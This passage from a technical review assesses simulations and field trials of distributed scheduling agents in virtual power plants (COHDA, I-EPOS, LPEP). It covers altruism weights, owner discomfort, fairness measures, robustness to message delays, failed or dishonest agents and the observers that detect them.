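A group can match its target closely and still cause its owners more discomfort than necessary. In the COHDA simulation that missed its target by only 0.7%, the owners had no preferences among their schedules. Hinrichs and colleagues also ran a test with penalties, setting α to 0.5 for all 30 heat and power units. Each unit had 200 four-hour schedules, each with a random penalty. Over 100 runs, the agents missed the target by an average of 33.12 kW out of 544.26 kW, or about 6%. The paper gives this as 0.06%, apparently again adding a percent sign to a fraction. The standard deviation was 17 kW, so errors of 3% or 9% were not unusual.

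Considering the owners probably worsens the match less than the increase from 0.7% to 6% suggests. The agents also had only a tenth as many schedules to choose from as before, which by itself worsens the match.

The owners' penalties fell to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random choices would have averaged about 0.5. With 200 evenly spread penalties, 0.02 corresponds to roughly an owner's fourth choice. Such a result is easy to reach here because the penalties were random and had nothing to do with when a unit runs. Even if every agent considered only its four favourite schedules, the group would have $4^{30}$, or about $10^{18}$, combinations with very different power profiles. Real owners often want the same hours, which leaves fewer combinations that suit them all. Hinrichs and colleagues tested only one value of α, so their result doesn't show how the group changes as its agents become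 more selfish.

### Avoiding cold starts in half of a plant

In the cold-start test by Nieße and colleagues, 15 agents that tried to avoid cold starts shared a plant with 15 that ignored them. For a target of 50 kWh, the agents that tried to avoid cold starts averaged 1.16 per schedule, and the others averaged 1.33.

Across six targets, the match with and without this preference differed by at most 0.44 percentage points, and it was slightly better with the preference in three of them.

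Comparing two halves of the same plant may exaggerate the benefit, though. If 15 units run steadily, the other 15 may have to switch on and off more often to fill the remaining gaps. The plant as a whole would then avoid fewer cold starts than the difference between the halves suggests. A fairer baseline would be the number of cold starts in a plant where no agent tries to avoid them.

### Penalties and market prices

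Schrage and colleagues varied how much their 25 self-interested agents had to pay for missing the target. They simulated a gas-based and an all-electric plant with a high penalty, with a low penalty, and with the option of selling power on the market at prices from one day in March 2023. The agents matched the target best with the high penalty and worst with the low penalty, with the market option in between. When market prices were high, agents held back power from the group, especially those with heat and power units.

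An outside market improved on the low penalty, possibly because a low penalty lets agents gain by overshooting the target. If the plant pays an agent 1 for each kilowatt and charges it 0.1 times the square of the group's error, the agent gains by overshooting until the charge for another kilowatt reaches 1, which happens at 5 kW over the target.

| Coefficient of the charge | Market price per kW | Agent's best deviation from the target |
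|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no market | 5 kW too much |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 2 kW too much |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 3 kW too little |
| 1 | no market | 0.5 kW too much |

A market price of 0.6 offsets part of the plant's payment, so the agent has less reason to overshoot. At 1.6, the agent would rather sell elsewhere and leave the group short. Schrage and colleagues write that market trading can replace the penalty, but it would be unreliable because its effect changes with the price from hour to hour.

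In the simulations, the payments for heat and electricity also shifted the agents' priorities between the two targets almost linearly. An operator could therefore use these payments to favour heat on a cold day. The results are of little use for judging what owners gave up under the high penalty, because the penalty dominated the profit calculation.

### Shuffled household schedules

Two larger studies of altruism, by Khalid and Pournaras and by Nikolić and colleagues, both use I-EPOS and the same household data. The loads come from simulated power flows in the US Pacific Northwest, divided among 5,600 consumers, of whom each study uses 1,000. Each household has ten possible schedules, each with 144 values, one for every five minutes over 12 hours. The household's preferred schedule is its original load, and the other nine contain the same values in random order.

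| Schedule | Number per household | Preference score | Discomfort in the 2026 study by Nikolić and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| original load | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 pairs of values swapped | 3 | 1/15 | 0.93 |
| 30 pairs of values swapped | 3 | 1/30 | 0.97 |
| all values shuffled | 3 | 1/144 | 0.99 |

Few households could carry out these alternatives. A dishwasher that runs for an hour accounts for twelve consecutive values, and shuffling would scatter them across half a day. Khalid and Pournaras acknowledge that real appliances have cycles that can't be divided and loads that can't be moved.

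Shuffling also makes it too easy to reach the global objective in the study by Nikolić and colleagues, which is to even out the group's total load. If 1,000 households peak at the same hour and each shuffles its load independently, the shared peak largely disappears without negotiation. The simulations therefore probably overstate how much a group gains when its members give up their favourite schedules.

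### The bend at α = 0.7

Khalid and Pournaras ran I-EPOS with a range of values for a selfishness weight, β. In their formula and results, 0 is altruistic and 1 is selfish, since the group's inefficiency rises with β. The altruism weight α is therefore 1 − β. Their list of symbols reverses the labels for 0 and 1.

As α fell from 1 to 0.7, the owners became noticeably more comfortable while inefficiency rose only slightly. Below 0.7, each further reduction added less comfort and more inefficiency. Khalid and Pournaras recommend this bend in the curve as a principled basis for choosing the weight.

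The bend is a useful starting point for an operator who doesn't know what inefficiency costs. Otherwise, the operator should choose α based on that cost. If overloading a transformer is very expensive, even the small loss of efficiency between α = 1 and α = 0.7 may be too much, and if spare capacity is plentiful, a lower α may be better. The value of 0.7 also depends on the units of discomfort and inefficiency, as weights do in any weighted sum.

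Selfishness benefited some agents more than others. With α at 0.25, agents near the root of the tree came close to their most comfortable schedules, while agents at the bottom more often ended up with less comfortable ones. This fits how I-EPOS works, because fewer agents can overrule a choice made near the root. Assigning positions at random evens out this advantage over many negotiations, but if the tree never changed, the same households would benefit every day.

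### Why most weights made little difference

Nikolić and colleagues varied the weights of inefficiency, average discomfort and unfairness in steps of 0.01, which produced 5,151 combinations that add up to 1. Only weights between 0.9 and 1 gave good control over the trade-off.

They attribute this to scale. The inefficiency is a much larger number than the other two, so it dominates the combined cost until its own weight is close to zero. Averaging the discomfort over the whole group widens the difference. Suppose one of 1,000 agents could reduce its owner's discomfort from 1 to 0 by switching schedules, but would raise the inefficiency by 0.01. The average discomfort would fall by only 0.001. If unfairness has no weight, the agent switches when

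$$0.001\, w_L > 0.01\, w_G ,$$

where $w_L$ is the weight of average discomfort and $w_G$ the weight of inefficiency. Because the two weights add up to 1, $w_L$ must exceed 0.91. If the switch raised the inefficiency by 1 instead of 0.01, $w_L$ would have to exceed 0.999, which lies between the last two steps of the sweep.

Most of the sweep therefore covered settings that differed little in practice. Only 1,056 of the 5,151 combinations give inefficiency a weight of 0.1 or less. Testing ratios such as 1 to 10, 1 to 100 and 1 to 1,000 would have covered the important range more evenly.

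The same effect may explain why Khalid and Pournaras found their bend at 0.7 with the same households and protocol. Their formula uses the owner's full discomfort rather than its small contribution to the group's average. The two versions would therefore treat an owner who wants "70% altruism" very differently.

### Who bears the discomfort

Nikolić and colleagues also optimised each objective alone to compare them. Optimising only efficiency left some owners with much more discomfort than others. Minimising only discomfort made all owners equally comfortable, but the agents did nothing to even out the total load. Optimising only fairness made discomfort much more equal and kept a significant part of the efficiency.

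In a test that gave inefficiency and unfairness a weight of 0.5 each, the results settled within 35 iterations. Unfairness dropped sharply on the household data but stayed about the same on the bike-sharing data, where discomfort was evenly distributed from the start. The paper's conclusion names the bike-sharing data as the clearest example of a few agents carrying too much of the burden, but its results suggest that the household data is the clearer example.

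Even there, a lower unfairness score need not mean that any owner is better off. Every alternative schedule has a discomfort of at least 0.93, so a household is either content or almost as uncomfortable as it can be. The effect is easy to calculate for agents that choose at random:

| Choice | Owners with their favourite schedule | Average discomfort | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| random among all ten schedules | 10% | 0.87 | 0.29 |
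| random among the nine alternatives | none | 0.96 | 0.02 |

Taking the favourite schedule away from the 10% who got it cuts unfairness by more than 90%, but makes nobody more comfortable. In the test with equal weights for inefficiency and unfairness, average discomfort had no weight, so nothing discouraged the agents from doing this. The drop in unfairness in that test could have come from relieving burdened owners, burdening comfortable ones, or both.

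Khalid and Pournaras used two measures of inequality, and these moved in opposite directions. As agents became more selfish, the standard deviation of discomfort fell but the Gini coefficient rose. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same discomfort and approaches 1 when one person has all of it. An example with ten owners shows how both can be correct:

| Group | Discomfort of the ten owners | Average | Standard deviation | Gini coefficient |
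|---|---|---|---|---|
| altruistic | five at 4, five at 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| selfish | nine at 0, one at 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The standard deviation measures differences in absolute terms, while the Gini coefficient measures them relative to the average. In the selfish group, one owner bears all the discomfort, but even that owner is better off than anyone in the altruistic group. A rising Gini coefficient is therefore not a good argument against selfishness when total discomfort is falling. An operator who worries about households dropping out would learn more from the discomfort of the worst-off owner.

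How much power a household uses also affects these figures. Khalid and Pournaras measure discomfort as the typical difference, in units of power, between the chosen and the preferred schedule. If one household uses twice as much power as another in every interval, the same rearrangement gives it twice the discomfort. Some of the measured inequality may therefore reflect differences in consumption.

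### Swapping time slots afterwards

An I-EPOS agent has to accept a whole schedule, even if only a few of its values are inconvenient. The slot exchange by Khalid and Pournaras lets agents swap individual values afterwards. The service that finds partners reserves both agents during a swap so that neither can join another. The process ends after a full round without a successful swap.

The simulated inefficiency did not change, as it should not when agents swap values within one interval. The printed constraint would also allow agents to swap values between intervals, which would change the total in each.

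The swaps helped most when agents had been fully altruistic, since their owners had given up the most comfort. In such groups, more than 80% of agents sought better schedules, and about 60% found a match. At lower values of α, more owners already had their favourite schedules, so they had less to gain. The swaps also reduced the standard deviation of discomfort and, for most weights, the Gini coefficient.

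Average comfort improved modestly, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the favourite schedule. With 1,000 agents, it rose by 0.04 when 40% took part, 0.06 when 60% did and 0.065 when 80% did. In another test, with 100 to 900 swaps, average comfort stayed between 0.79 and 0.82. Individual agents can lose comfort even when the average rises, because they may accept swaps that take them further from their preferred values.

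The swaps can also change how much energy a household receives. Suppose a household wants 1 kW at 18:00 and nothing at 09:00, but its schedule has these values reversed. It finds a partner for 18:00 but not for 09:00, so it now uses 1 kW in both intervals. It receives 0.083 kWh more than planned, and its partner receives that much less. One such swap hardly matters, but a schedule has 144 intervals, and an electric car that loses power in several of them may not be ready in the morning. Khalid and Pournaras keep the group's total energy constant, but not each household's. A second condition could require every agent to complete swaps in pairs that cancel out any change in its total energy, although this would make partners harder to find.

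### Preferences of 51 real people

In *Appliance-level Flexible Scheduling for Socio-technical Smart Grid Optimization*, Fanitabasi and Pournaras (2019) surveyed 51 participants from a university campaign over four days in February 2018. Participants used a phone app to enter when they wanted to run their appliances and how far each start time could move. On average, they allowed shifts of 34 minutes for a kettle and up to 60 minutes for a hob or tumble dryer. These limits are far tighter than those in the shuffled data, where a load can move anywhere within 12 hours.

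The participants also rated the statement "I would like to accept discomfort to make more efficient energy usage." Fanitabasi and Pournaras turned the answers into individual weights, which averaged 0.52 when expressed as α. The printed shares for the five answers add up to 118%, so the exact distribution is uncertain. The appliances' power use came from measurements in 20 other households, which the researchers matched to the participants by features such as household size.

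I-EPOS then tried to even out the total demand. Selfishness could affect the result through α and through the ten schedules each agent listed. When agents listed only their ten most comfortable schedules, these were so similar that there was little to coordinate. With more varied lists that still favoured comfort, I-EPOS cut the variance of total demand by 54% if all agents had an α of 1 or 0.5, and by 52% if they used the participants' own weights. It still cut the variance by 21% when agents chose from their lists fully selfishly.

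A plant cannot guarantee altruism by setting α, because an owner can agree to a high α and still contribute almost nothing by offering ten nearly identical schedules. Rewarding variety in the schedules each owner offers might work better, but the plant would then need to check that the devices can follow them.

The weight also mattered, most of all with the lists that favoured comfort but included some variety. Fanitabasi and Pournaras report that the variance was 44% higher when all agents were fully selfish than when all were fully altruistic, and that it rose by 62% when only 30% of them became fully selfish. The 44% is probably the difference as a share of the higher variance, which would make the actual increase about 80%.

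The 30% who became selfish in that test had the lowest α among the participants willing to cooperate. The group therefore depended even on its less altruistic members, and losing the most altruistic ones might have done more harm. When agents listed their least comfortable schedules instead, the group could still reduce the variance by 17% after 40% of the participants stopped cooperating.

Those uncomfortable lists also produced the lowest unfairness, 0.133, compared with 0.304 for the lists that favoured comfort but included some variety. Their unfairness was low because most owners had a discomfort close to the maximum of 1. The standard deviation had the same weakness in the shuffled data, but this simulation was based on people's stated preferences.

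The discomfort scale has another flaw. It assigns a value of 1 to the largest shift an owner allows, whether that is ten minutes or two hours. An owner who allows only ten minutes is therefore treated as suffering as much from a ten-minute shift as an owner who allows two hours does from a two-hour shift, which rewards people for understating their flexibility. The participants also only stated their preferences and didn't have to live with the rescheduled appliances.

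### Selfish and social agents in the same group

Agents in these I-EPOS tests cannot change their behaviour after seeing how others fare. *A mechanism to promote social behaviour in household load balancing* (Brooks, Powers and Borg, 2020) simulates 96 households whose agents can. Each household wants to use appliances in four one-hour slots a day, and each slot has room for 16 households. The slots are first allocated at random, and agents can then swap them. A household's satisfaction is the share of its requested slots that its agent obtains.

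Selfish agents accept a swap only if it gives them a slot they want. Social agents also accept swaps that make no difference to them, either always or only to repay a favour, depending on the version. At the end of each day, some agents compare themselves with another agent chosen at random. If the other agent is more satisfied, they copy its strategy with a probability equal to the difference in satisfaction. For example, an agent with a satisfaction of 0.5 that observes one with 0.75 has a 25% chance of switching.

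| Group | Agents always help | Agents help only to repay favours |
|---|---|---|
| all social | near the optimum of 0.91 on the first day | near the optimum after about 100 days |
| half selfish at first | selfish agents benefit at the expense of social ones and persist | selfish agents fall behind and almost disappear |

Unconditional help works best when everyone offers it. But in a mixed group, selfish agents collect favours without returning them, so other agents have little reason to become social. Keeping track of favours slows the group down at first, because nobody owes anything on the first day, but it makes selfishness unprofitable. This partly answers how a group can avoid collapse when agents choose their own degree of altruism, a question Hinrichs and colleagues left open.

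The answer covers only the easiest kind of altruism, in which a social agent never gives up a slot its owner wants and so loses nothing by helping. An agent with a high α may have to accept real discomfort, and the simulation doesn't show whether owners would return that kind of favour. Agents can also return favours only if they meet again. In a virtual power plant that forms a new group for every sale, an agent might never again meet one it has helped.

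*Promoting Social Behaviour in Reducing Peak Electricity Consumption* (Brooks, Powers and Borg, 2022) repeated the comparison with a different rule for ending each day's swaps. Purely selfish groups reached an average satisfaction of 0.683 on the first day and didn't improve. Purely social groups that tracked favours started at 0.696 and reached 0.834 after 100 days. Over 100 runs, even the worst social group did better than the best selfish one.

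The 2022 study also used data on when real households run their appliances, and found that smaller and more diverse communities coordinated better than larger ones. Khalid and Pournaras, however, generally saw larger gains in larger groups, where agents had more potential partners. Favours may explain the difference, because two agents in a small community are more likely to meet again and return a favour.

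## Tests with delayed messages, failures and false data

Most simulations of schedule quality and altruism assume that messages arrive, agents keep running, devices follow their schedules and agents tell the truth. Researchers call a protocol robust if it still works when one of these assumptions fails, but a protocol that works with delayed messages may not work with failed agents, wrong forecasts or false information. For example, COHDA's convergence proof covers only delayed messages, including lost ones that the network resends until they arrive.

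### Slow messages

Hinrichs and colleagues delayed every message in their simulation by a random number of time steps. They raised the longest possible delay from 1 step to 10 and ran each setting 100 times. The delays did not affect how closely the final schedules matched the target, but the negotiations took longer, in proportion to the longest possible delay.

The agents sent the fewest messages in total with a small delay of one or two steps per message. One plausible reason is that random delays stagger the agents' responses. Without them, agents that learn of a surplus at the same moment all correct it at once, as C and D did when both dropped from 6 to 4 kW.

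These negotiations had no deadline. *Evaluation of Communication Infrastructures for Distributed Optimization of Virtual Power Plant Schedules* (Oest, Radtke and colleagues, 2021) tested COHDA with a deadline. In the simulation, a virtual power plant sells a cut in output to a grid operator that expects an overloaded transformer. Trading closes five minutes before delivery, so the agents have five minutes to agree. In one example, 20 heat and power units that had planned to produce 4 MW must produce 3.2 MW for an hour. The result is acceptable if, in every interval, the plant misses its target by no more than 3% of the cut it sold, or 24 kW in this example.

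The agents communicated over one of two simulated wireless networks. CDMA 450 needs few base stations, penetrates buildings well and can be reserved for the electricity grid, while LTE Advanced is a public mobile network. A message typically took about 0.8 seconds on either network. A failed base station or a jammer made little difference. Heavy background traffic multiplied the typical delay by two to five on LTE and by eight to ten on CDMA 450, and some messages took up to 40 seconds.

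| Agents | Time to finish the negotiation |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2 to 3 minutes without heavy traffic; 4 to 10 minutes longer with heavy traffic on CDMA 450 |
| 50 | more than 5 minutes in every case, usually by 2 to 3 minutes and occasionally by 13 |
| 100 | 40 to 45 minutes |

Slow messages worsen the schedule only if the agents run out of time. Without a time limit, the agents always stayed within the 3% tolerance. When Oest and colleagues stopped them after five minutes, groups of 100 far exceeded it, while groups that were nearly finished lost little accuracy.

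The 40 minutes that 100 agents took to negotiate were due more to the computer than to the network. The negotiations took almost as long when messages arrived instantly, because all the agents shared one virtual machine, which probably could not run them in parallel. Agents with their own computers might finish much sooner.

By a rough calculation of the network's effect alone, the 170 or so steps of the 2013 simulation would take a little over two minutes at 0.8 seconds per step and about 23 minutes at 8 seconds per step. Even a small plant with fast computers could therefore miss a five-minute deadline if the network is busy.

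Agents can save time by not seeking improvements the buyer doesn't need. In a further test, they kept their best configuration once it was within the tolerance in every interval. This shortened negotiations by 15% to 32% with 20 agents and by 43% to 55% with 100. Groups of 50 then finished within five minutes or slightly later, except in heavy traffic. Groups of 100 still overran by 13 to 21 minutes.

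Oest and colleagues also suggest that an operator could switch to central optimisation when time is short and the network is busy. A central planner would have to collect each device's current state, but it would avoid the many rounds of messages. The plant would have to keep such a planner on standby.

The test has two limits. The agents' waiting times were fixed, based on average delays measured earlier in a network simulation. The simulated network also resent lost data, so a jammer could delay messages but not remove them.

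### Lost messages

A COHDA agent usually recovers from a lost message, because the next one contains everything the sender knows. Losses matter most among the last messages, which spread the final configuration, because no later ones follow. In a plain ring, this configuration travels in both directions from the agent that found it. If one message is lost in each direction before the two paths meet, the agents in between never receive the configuration. With 30 agents, a random loss of 5% of messages and no resending, this would happen in about 45% of negotiations. Extra links make it much less likely by providing other routes.

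I-EPOS is more sensitive to lost messages, because each parent waits for all its children. A tree of 30 agents needs 58 messages per iteration, so with the same 5% loss, only about one iteration in 20 would finish without a resend. Resending lost messages solves the problem for both protocols, but in the tree a single resend can delay every agent.

### Failed agents

In a tree, the damage from a failed agent depends on its position. In a full binary tree of 1,023 agents, a failed leaf cuts off no other agents, while the failure of one of the root's two children cuts off 510. On average, a failure separates eight other agents from the root. By contrast, even a plain ring of COHDA agents stays connected after one failure, because the remaining agents form a line.

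Agents that stay connected do not always reach a good result. In *Communication Robustness in Cyber-Physical Energy Systems based on Controlled Self-Organization*, Frost (2026) simulated a neighbourhood whose agents use COHDA to consume as much locally generated power as possible. Frost first ran the simulation 100 times without disturbances and counted any result between the worst and the best as normal. This standard is lenient because a disturbed run passes if it does no worse than the worst undisturbed one.

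When one agent stopped responding during a negotiation, the others still matched the target within the normal range. The failed agent had already sent a suitable schedule, and the others kept it in their configurations. But every run lasted until its time limit, because the method for detecting the end of a negotiation waited for an answer from the failed agent.

This good match holds only if the device still follows the schedule. If the device has failed along with its agent, the group's plan includes power that the device won't produce. In the 2013 simulation, losing one of the 30 units would leave an average gap of about 3%, more than four times the error that remained after the agents' negotiation.

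Frost also cut the link between the neighbourhood and its aggregator, which passes on limits from the grid operator. The agents kept negotiating and matched their own target as well as before, but they no longer received those limits, so the grid could be overloaded even when the match was good.

### Replacing a failed agent

To repair such failures, Frost added observers, which watch for unusual behaviour, and controllers, which respond to it. A controller removes the failed agent from the communication graph. If the agent's device still works, the controller can also assign it to another agent, so that the plant does not lose the device because of a software fault.

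Frost compared a central controller, a separate controller for each agent, and a combination of the two. The match with the target did not differ significantly between them. This is weak evidence that they are equally good, because after a single failure the match was within the normal range even without a controller. The designs differ in the information they need, since an agent's own controller could take over a neighbour's device only if it had the device's type and address.

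A harder test shut down a growing share of the agents, up to half. In a group of 50, the remaining agents often found no solution without a controller, but they returned to the normal range with any of the three controller designs.

This result probably does not apply to COHDA. The agents failed because they did not receive confirmations of accepted offers in time, and only LPEP, the offer-based protocol, uses those confirmations. An LPEP agent waits for confirmation from every agent whose offer it has accepted. If it accepts five offers and each sender has a 50% chance of shutting down before confirming, all five confirmations arrive only about 3% of the time. COHDA agents can continue with the last schedule they received from an agent that has stopped responding, so they are less likely to end up without a solution.

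### Split networks

A split network can cause larger errors than a failed agent, because each part may try to meet the whole target. Suppose 30 heat and power units have a target of 60 kW, but the network splits into two groups of 15 before they start. Each group can produce up to 70.5 kW, so both may deliver 60 kW, for a total of 120 kW.

The error is smaller if the split happens late, because each group then still has the other's last known schedules. But if the total is 4 kW too high, both groups may cut 4 kW, leaving the plant 4 kW short. The groups could avoid this by returning to the last configuration that both had received, but they would first have to notice the split and know which configuration that was.

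I-EPOS limits such double corrections because a branch that has lost its parent cannot get a change approved. If the branch keeps its schedules from the last complete iteration, the rest of the tree can continue to plan around them, but the branch can no longer help to close a gap. If the branch instead continues as a separate tree, as I-EPOS's developers have proposed, it faces the same risk as a split COHDA group.

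### Wrong forecasts

Even with perfect communication, a group of agents has to revise its schedules when forecasts are wrong. Suppose a heat and power unit is committed to supplying 3 kW until 20:00, but the evening is warmer than expected and its heat store will be full by 19:00. At 18:30, its agent predicts that the unit will have to stop an hour early. The other agents then have to arrange a replacement for the missing 3 kW during that hour.

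When agents renegotiate, they cannot reuse their old lists of schedules. A unit that shut down at 18:15 and must stay off for two hours can't run before 20:15, even if its original list included a schedule with full output at 19:00. Each agent therefore has to generate new schedules from the current state of its device. The group then negotiates only the remaining intervals.

The agents in the test by Oest and colleagues replanned in this way, but after a new sale rather than a forecast error. Each agent set its device model to the state the device would reach under the old schedule, then generated 2,500 new schedules from that state. The agents negotiated the four intervals of the sale and a fifth for returning to the original plan.

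The time a group takes to agree on a new schedule determines which errors it can correct. A group that needs three minutes can respond to a deviation in the next 15-minute interval, but one that needs 40 minutes can correct only what it foresees at least 40 minutes ahead, and the plant has to pay for imbalances that occur sooner. Wrong forecasts make fast communication more important because each one gives the agents a new deadline.

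One remedy is to avoid involving the whole group, as Nieße's DynaSCOPE does by handling deviations in stages. LPEP also starts locally, with neighbours passing on only the part of a request that they cannot supply. Frost, Heiken and colleagues used LPEP in *Detecting and Analyzing Agent Communication Anomalies in Distributed Energy System Control* (2024) for a group of batteries whose agents ask for power when a load forecast shows that they may not meet their commitments.

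In the undisturbed data, the agents sent about 13 messages for each negotiation they started. A full COHDA negotiation between 30 agents took about 7,500 messages in the 2013 simulation. The tasks differ, but the gap suggests that small errors rarely justify a new negotiation between all the agents. The message count does not measure how well the batteries met their commitments afterwards.

### Agents that send false information

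Frost and colleagues made one of the battery agents regularly request power it didn't need. One false request a minute roughly doubled the number of messages in the whole group. One every 15 minutes raised it by about a quarter according to the paper's percentages, although its message counts suggest about half. The other agents reserved power for these requests. Some then could not meet their own commitments and had to start further negotiations, so the disruption spread among agents that were working correctly.

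False schedules can do more harm than false requests, because they become part of the group's plan. In Frost's neighbourhood simulation, one agent sometimes reported power values that its device could not deliver. Frost scored how strongly each type of incident disturbed the group, across several measures:

| Incident | Highest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| failed agent | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| broken link to the aggregator | 0.05 | 0.03 |
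| delayed messages | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| false power values | 1.06 | 0.01 |

False values usually did little harm, but occasionally they did a lot. In later tests, the final match stayed within the normal range even when the false values were large. Frost attributes this to the agents' memory of earlier solutions. The manipulated agent falsified only some of its messages, so the other agents often had a valid configuration and rejected false ones that matched the target less closely.

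This memory does not protect against a false schedule that seems to improve the match. Suppose A, which can produce only 3 or 6 kW, claims it can produce 2 kW. That claim and B's 8 kW appear to meet the 10 kW target exactly. Every agent adopts this configuration, and no other can replace it because its apparent error is already zero. But A actually produces at least 3 kW, so the plant misses its target by at least 1 kW.

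A close match is not evidence that a group has withstood an attack, so Frost counts a solution as sound only if every device can carry out its part.

An agent can also falsely report how good a configuration is. Frost describes earlier work with Afrin, Nieße and Ardakanian in which one agent kept falsely reporting that it had found a better solution, and the negotiations ran until their time limit. COHDA agents can guard against this by calculating the error themselves from the schedules in the message. I-EPOS agents can check less, because a parent receives only a sum of schedules and can't tell whether those schedules exist.

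### Which checks detect it

Simple rules are enough to detect a silent agent. Agents often send measurements or status reports at regular intervals, so an observer can check for missing reports without reading any messages.

False power values are harder to detect because normal values vary widely. Frost used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on normal messages should reconstruct unusual ones poorly, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm.

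Observers that saw only the sender, the time and the amount of traffic could not detect false values reliably. They had to read the messages. Knowing the device's limits as well often helped only slightly, since a false value can lie within those limits. The best results came from observers that each watched a single agent:

| Manipulated agent | Small false values | Medium false values | Large false values |
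|---|---|---|---|
| generator | unreliable | reliable | reliable |
| consumer | unreliable | partly reliable | reliable |
| storage unit | unreliable | unreliable | unreliable |

In the reliable cases, the observers scored above 0.8 on every measure, including the share of false messages they found and the share of alarms that were correct. For storage units, fewer than 30% of alarms were correct even when the false values were large. Storage can both charge and discharge, so few values look unusual. Frost notes that scores were above 0.8 in an earlier test with more realistic battery data, so the simulated storage units may have been unusually erratic.

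Watching the whole group was generally less effective, because honest agents also change their behaviour in response to the false values. In one test, Frost combined an observer of a single agent with a central observer that could not read the messages. The combined accuracy score, which would be 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.52 to 0.28 when the two observers had equal weight.

A central observer is still useful for other kinds of attack. It was better at detecting needless requests sent every 15 minutes, while an observer of the manipulated agent was better at detecting those sent every minute. Frost therefore recommends using both, with the central observer watching only the pattern of communication.

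A false alarm does harm if it leads a controller to exclude an honest agent. False alarms would probably be more common in a real plant than in these tests, where each single-agent observer watched the agent that Frost had manipulated. A plant's operator wouldn't know in advance which agent to watch, so every agent would need an observer, and any alarm about an honest agent would be false. Requiring several alarms before excluding an agent would reduce wrongful exclusions, but would also leave a dishonest agent in place longer.

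Reading messages also conflicts with some privacy methods. COHDA neighbours already receive one another's schedules, so they could run these checks without new data. But with secure summation, an observer outside the agent would see only masked values. The plant could still compare each device's meter reading with its promised schedule, but only after the imbalance had occurred and only if someone had access to both.

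## Laboratory and field trials

Tests on real equipment can show whether devices follow the schedules their agents agree to. Few such tests have combined real devices, real communication links and agents that negotiate with one another.

### Moving agents out of the simulator

*Testbed Application of Energy Agents* describes a step between simulation and field use, in which researchers move an agent to its own hardware while the rest of the energy system remains simulated. Most of the new problems at this step come from communication between agents on different platforms.

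Fanitabasi, Gaere and Pournaras (2020), in *A Self-Integration Testbed for Decentralized Socio-technical Systems*, ran I-EPOS both as a simulation and with live agents that exchanged messages over a standard network protocol. Each agent, in a group of 50 to 300, chose among four charging schedules for an electric car. The schedules had a value for every minute of one, three or seven days, so the longest had 10,080 values. After ten iterations, the global cost in the live version was within 2% of the simulated one. After 50 iterations, the owners' average discomfort differed by at most 2.6% between the two versions.

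The close match is not very surprising, because both versions used the same algorithm and data, and the live agents ran on servers rather than in car chargers. The test shows that the software works outside the simulator, but not that a car would follow the schedule.

A longer test ran for a month in late 2019 with 150 to 250 agents. On a typical day, agents joined or left about 3,000 times and changed their lists of schedules about 80,000 times. I-EPOS kept completing negotiations without crashing, but they took about 2.6 times as long in the busiest periods as in the quietest. A fast server can therefore handle rebuilding the tree. The changes seem to have taken effect between negotiations, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when an agent fails during one.

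Laboratories have also tried agents on energy equipment. In 2015, Fraunhofer ISE, a German institute for solar energy research, reported on agents that settled most control tasks directly with neighbouring agents, which left less work for central control. Woltmann (2022) tested agents for industrial sites that run on standard industrial components and connect to a virtual power plant's existing software, so an operator can introduce them step by step.

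### COHDA with fourteen real projects

*Controlled Self-Organization in Smart Grids* (Nieße and Tröschel, 2016) presented ISAAC, a program that pools and schedules small energy units. ISAAC's agents negotiate using COHDA. The paper also proposed an observer and a controller to supervise the agents. According to Frost and colleagues, operators can be suspicious of fully decentralised control because nobody can look into the process as it happens, so they might want this supervision.

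Around 2021, the German research project DESIGNETZ used ISAAC in a live test. In *Live Testing of Flexibilities on Distribution Grid Level*, Erlemeyer, Rehtanz and colleagues describe connecting 14 real pilot projects, ranging from 5 kW to 22 MW, and 3,755 simulated units to a simulated grid for the year 2035.

Each project reported its planned power and its flexibility for the next six hours, in 15-minute intervals. The software then chose schedules in two phases. In the market phase, it gave each unit the schedule that did most to balance supply and demand across Germany, without negotiation. It then calculated the power flows in the simulated grid. If these broke a limit, ISAAC's agents looked for schedules that solved the problem, taking into account how strongly each unit affected the overloaded line. The earlier simulations had left out these grid limits.

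The agents first tried to bring the grid back within its limits, and only then considered the owners' interests. A unit that kept its cheapest schedule had a penalty of 0. Any other schedule had a fixed penalty that depended only on the unit's type of technology, so a €1 loss for one owner counted the same as a €100 loss for another owner with the same type of unit.

To limit computing time, Erlemeyer and colleagues gave each unit only five schedules, compared with 2,000 in the main COHDA simulation of 2013. With so few to choose from, a schedule that relieved a line at 18:00 might put more power on it at 20:00. The grid calculation and the agents took turns correcting such side effects, but some violations remained after an acceptable number of rounds. Transformers that adjust their own voltage had already solved most voltage problems at the lower voltage levels, so the agents didn't have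 to deal with them.

Large amounts of data and repeated communication handshakes between systems also slowed responses, and some subsystems crashed. Erlemeyer and colleagues doubt that the setup could handle many more units in its current form. They suggest using simplified digital copies of the plants to reduce data traffic.

The test is better evidence about connecting real plants than about negotiation between them, because ISAAC was one component of a central control system that also generated every unit's list of schedules. Erlemeyer and colleagues fed the real projects' actual power back into the simulation, but they don't report how closely the projects followed their schedules, which can't be measured by simulation alone.

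### Battery swarms

The MIRAGE project of 2019 and 2020 put agents in charge of separate batteries. *Battery Storage Demonstration Projects* (Astero, Mäki and colleagues, 2021) reports that each battery first had to serve its owner, for example by lowering a factory's peak load. The agents then pooled the remaining flexibility and offered it to energy markets. This is a simple way to combine local and global objectives, because the group can use only what the owner doesn't need.

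Schrage and colleagues write that the agents could also correct forecast errors among themselves, and describe the trial as part field test and part laboratory test. Astero and colleagues call it a field trial and explain that detailed results are not public because industry paid for the trial. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well the swarm met its commitments.

In *Challenges in Cyber-Physical Energy Systems*, Nieße gives a timeline of the Oldenburg group's attempts to put its research into practice. The group founded a start-up to sell flexibility from virtual power plants that form anew for each sale, but later stopped it and took the software back into research. By 2022, the group had completed a field trial for frequency containment reserve, which corrects small changes in grid frequency within seconds, and industrial partners had products. Nieße's advice is to "bring some time &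 be humble", to understand the regulations and to remember that the system's operation has to be guaranteed.

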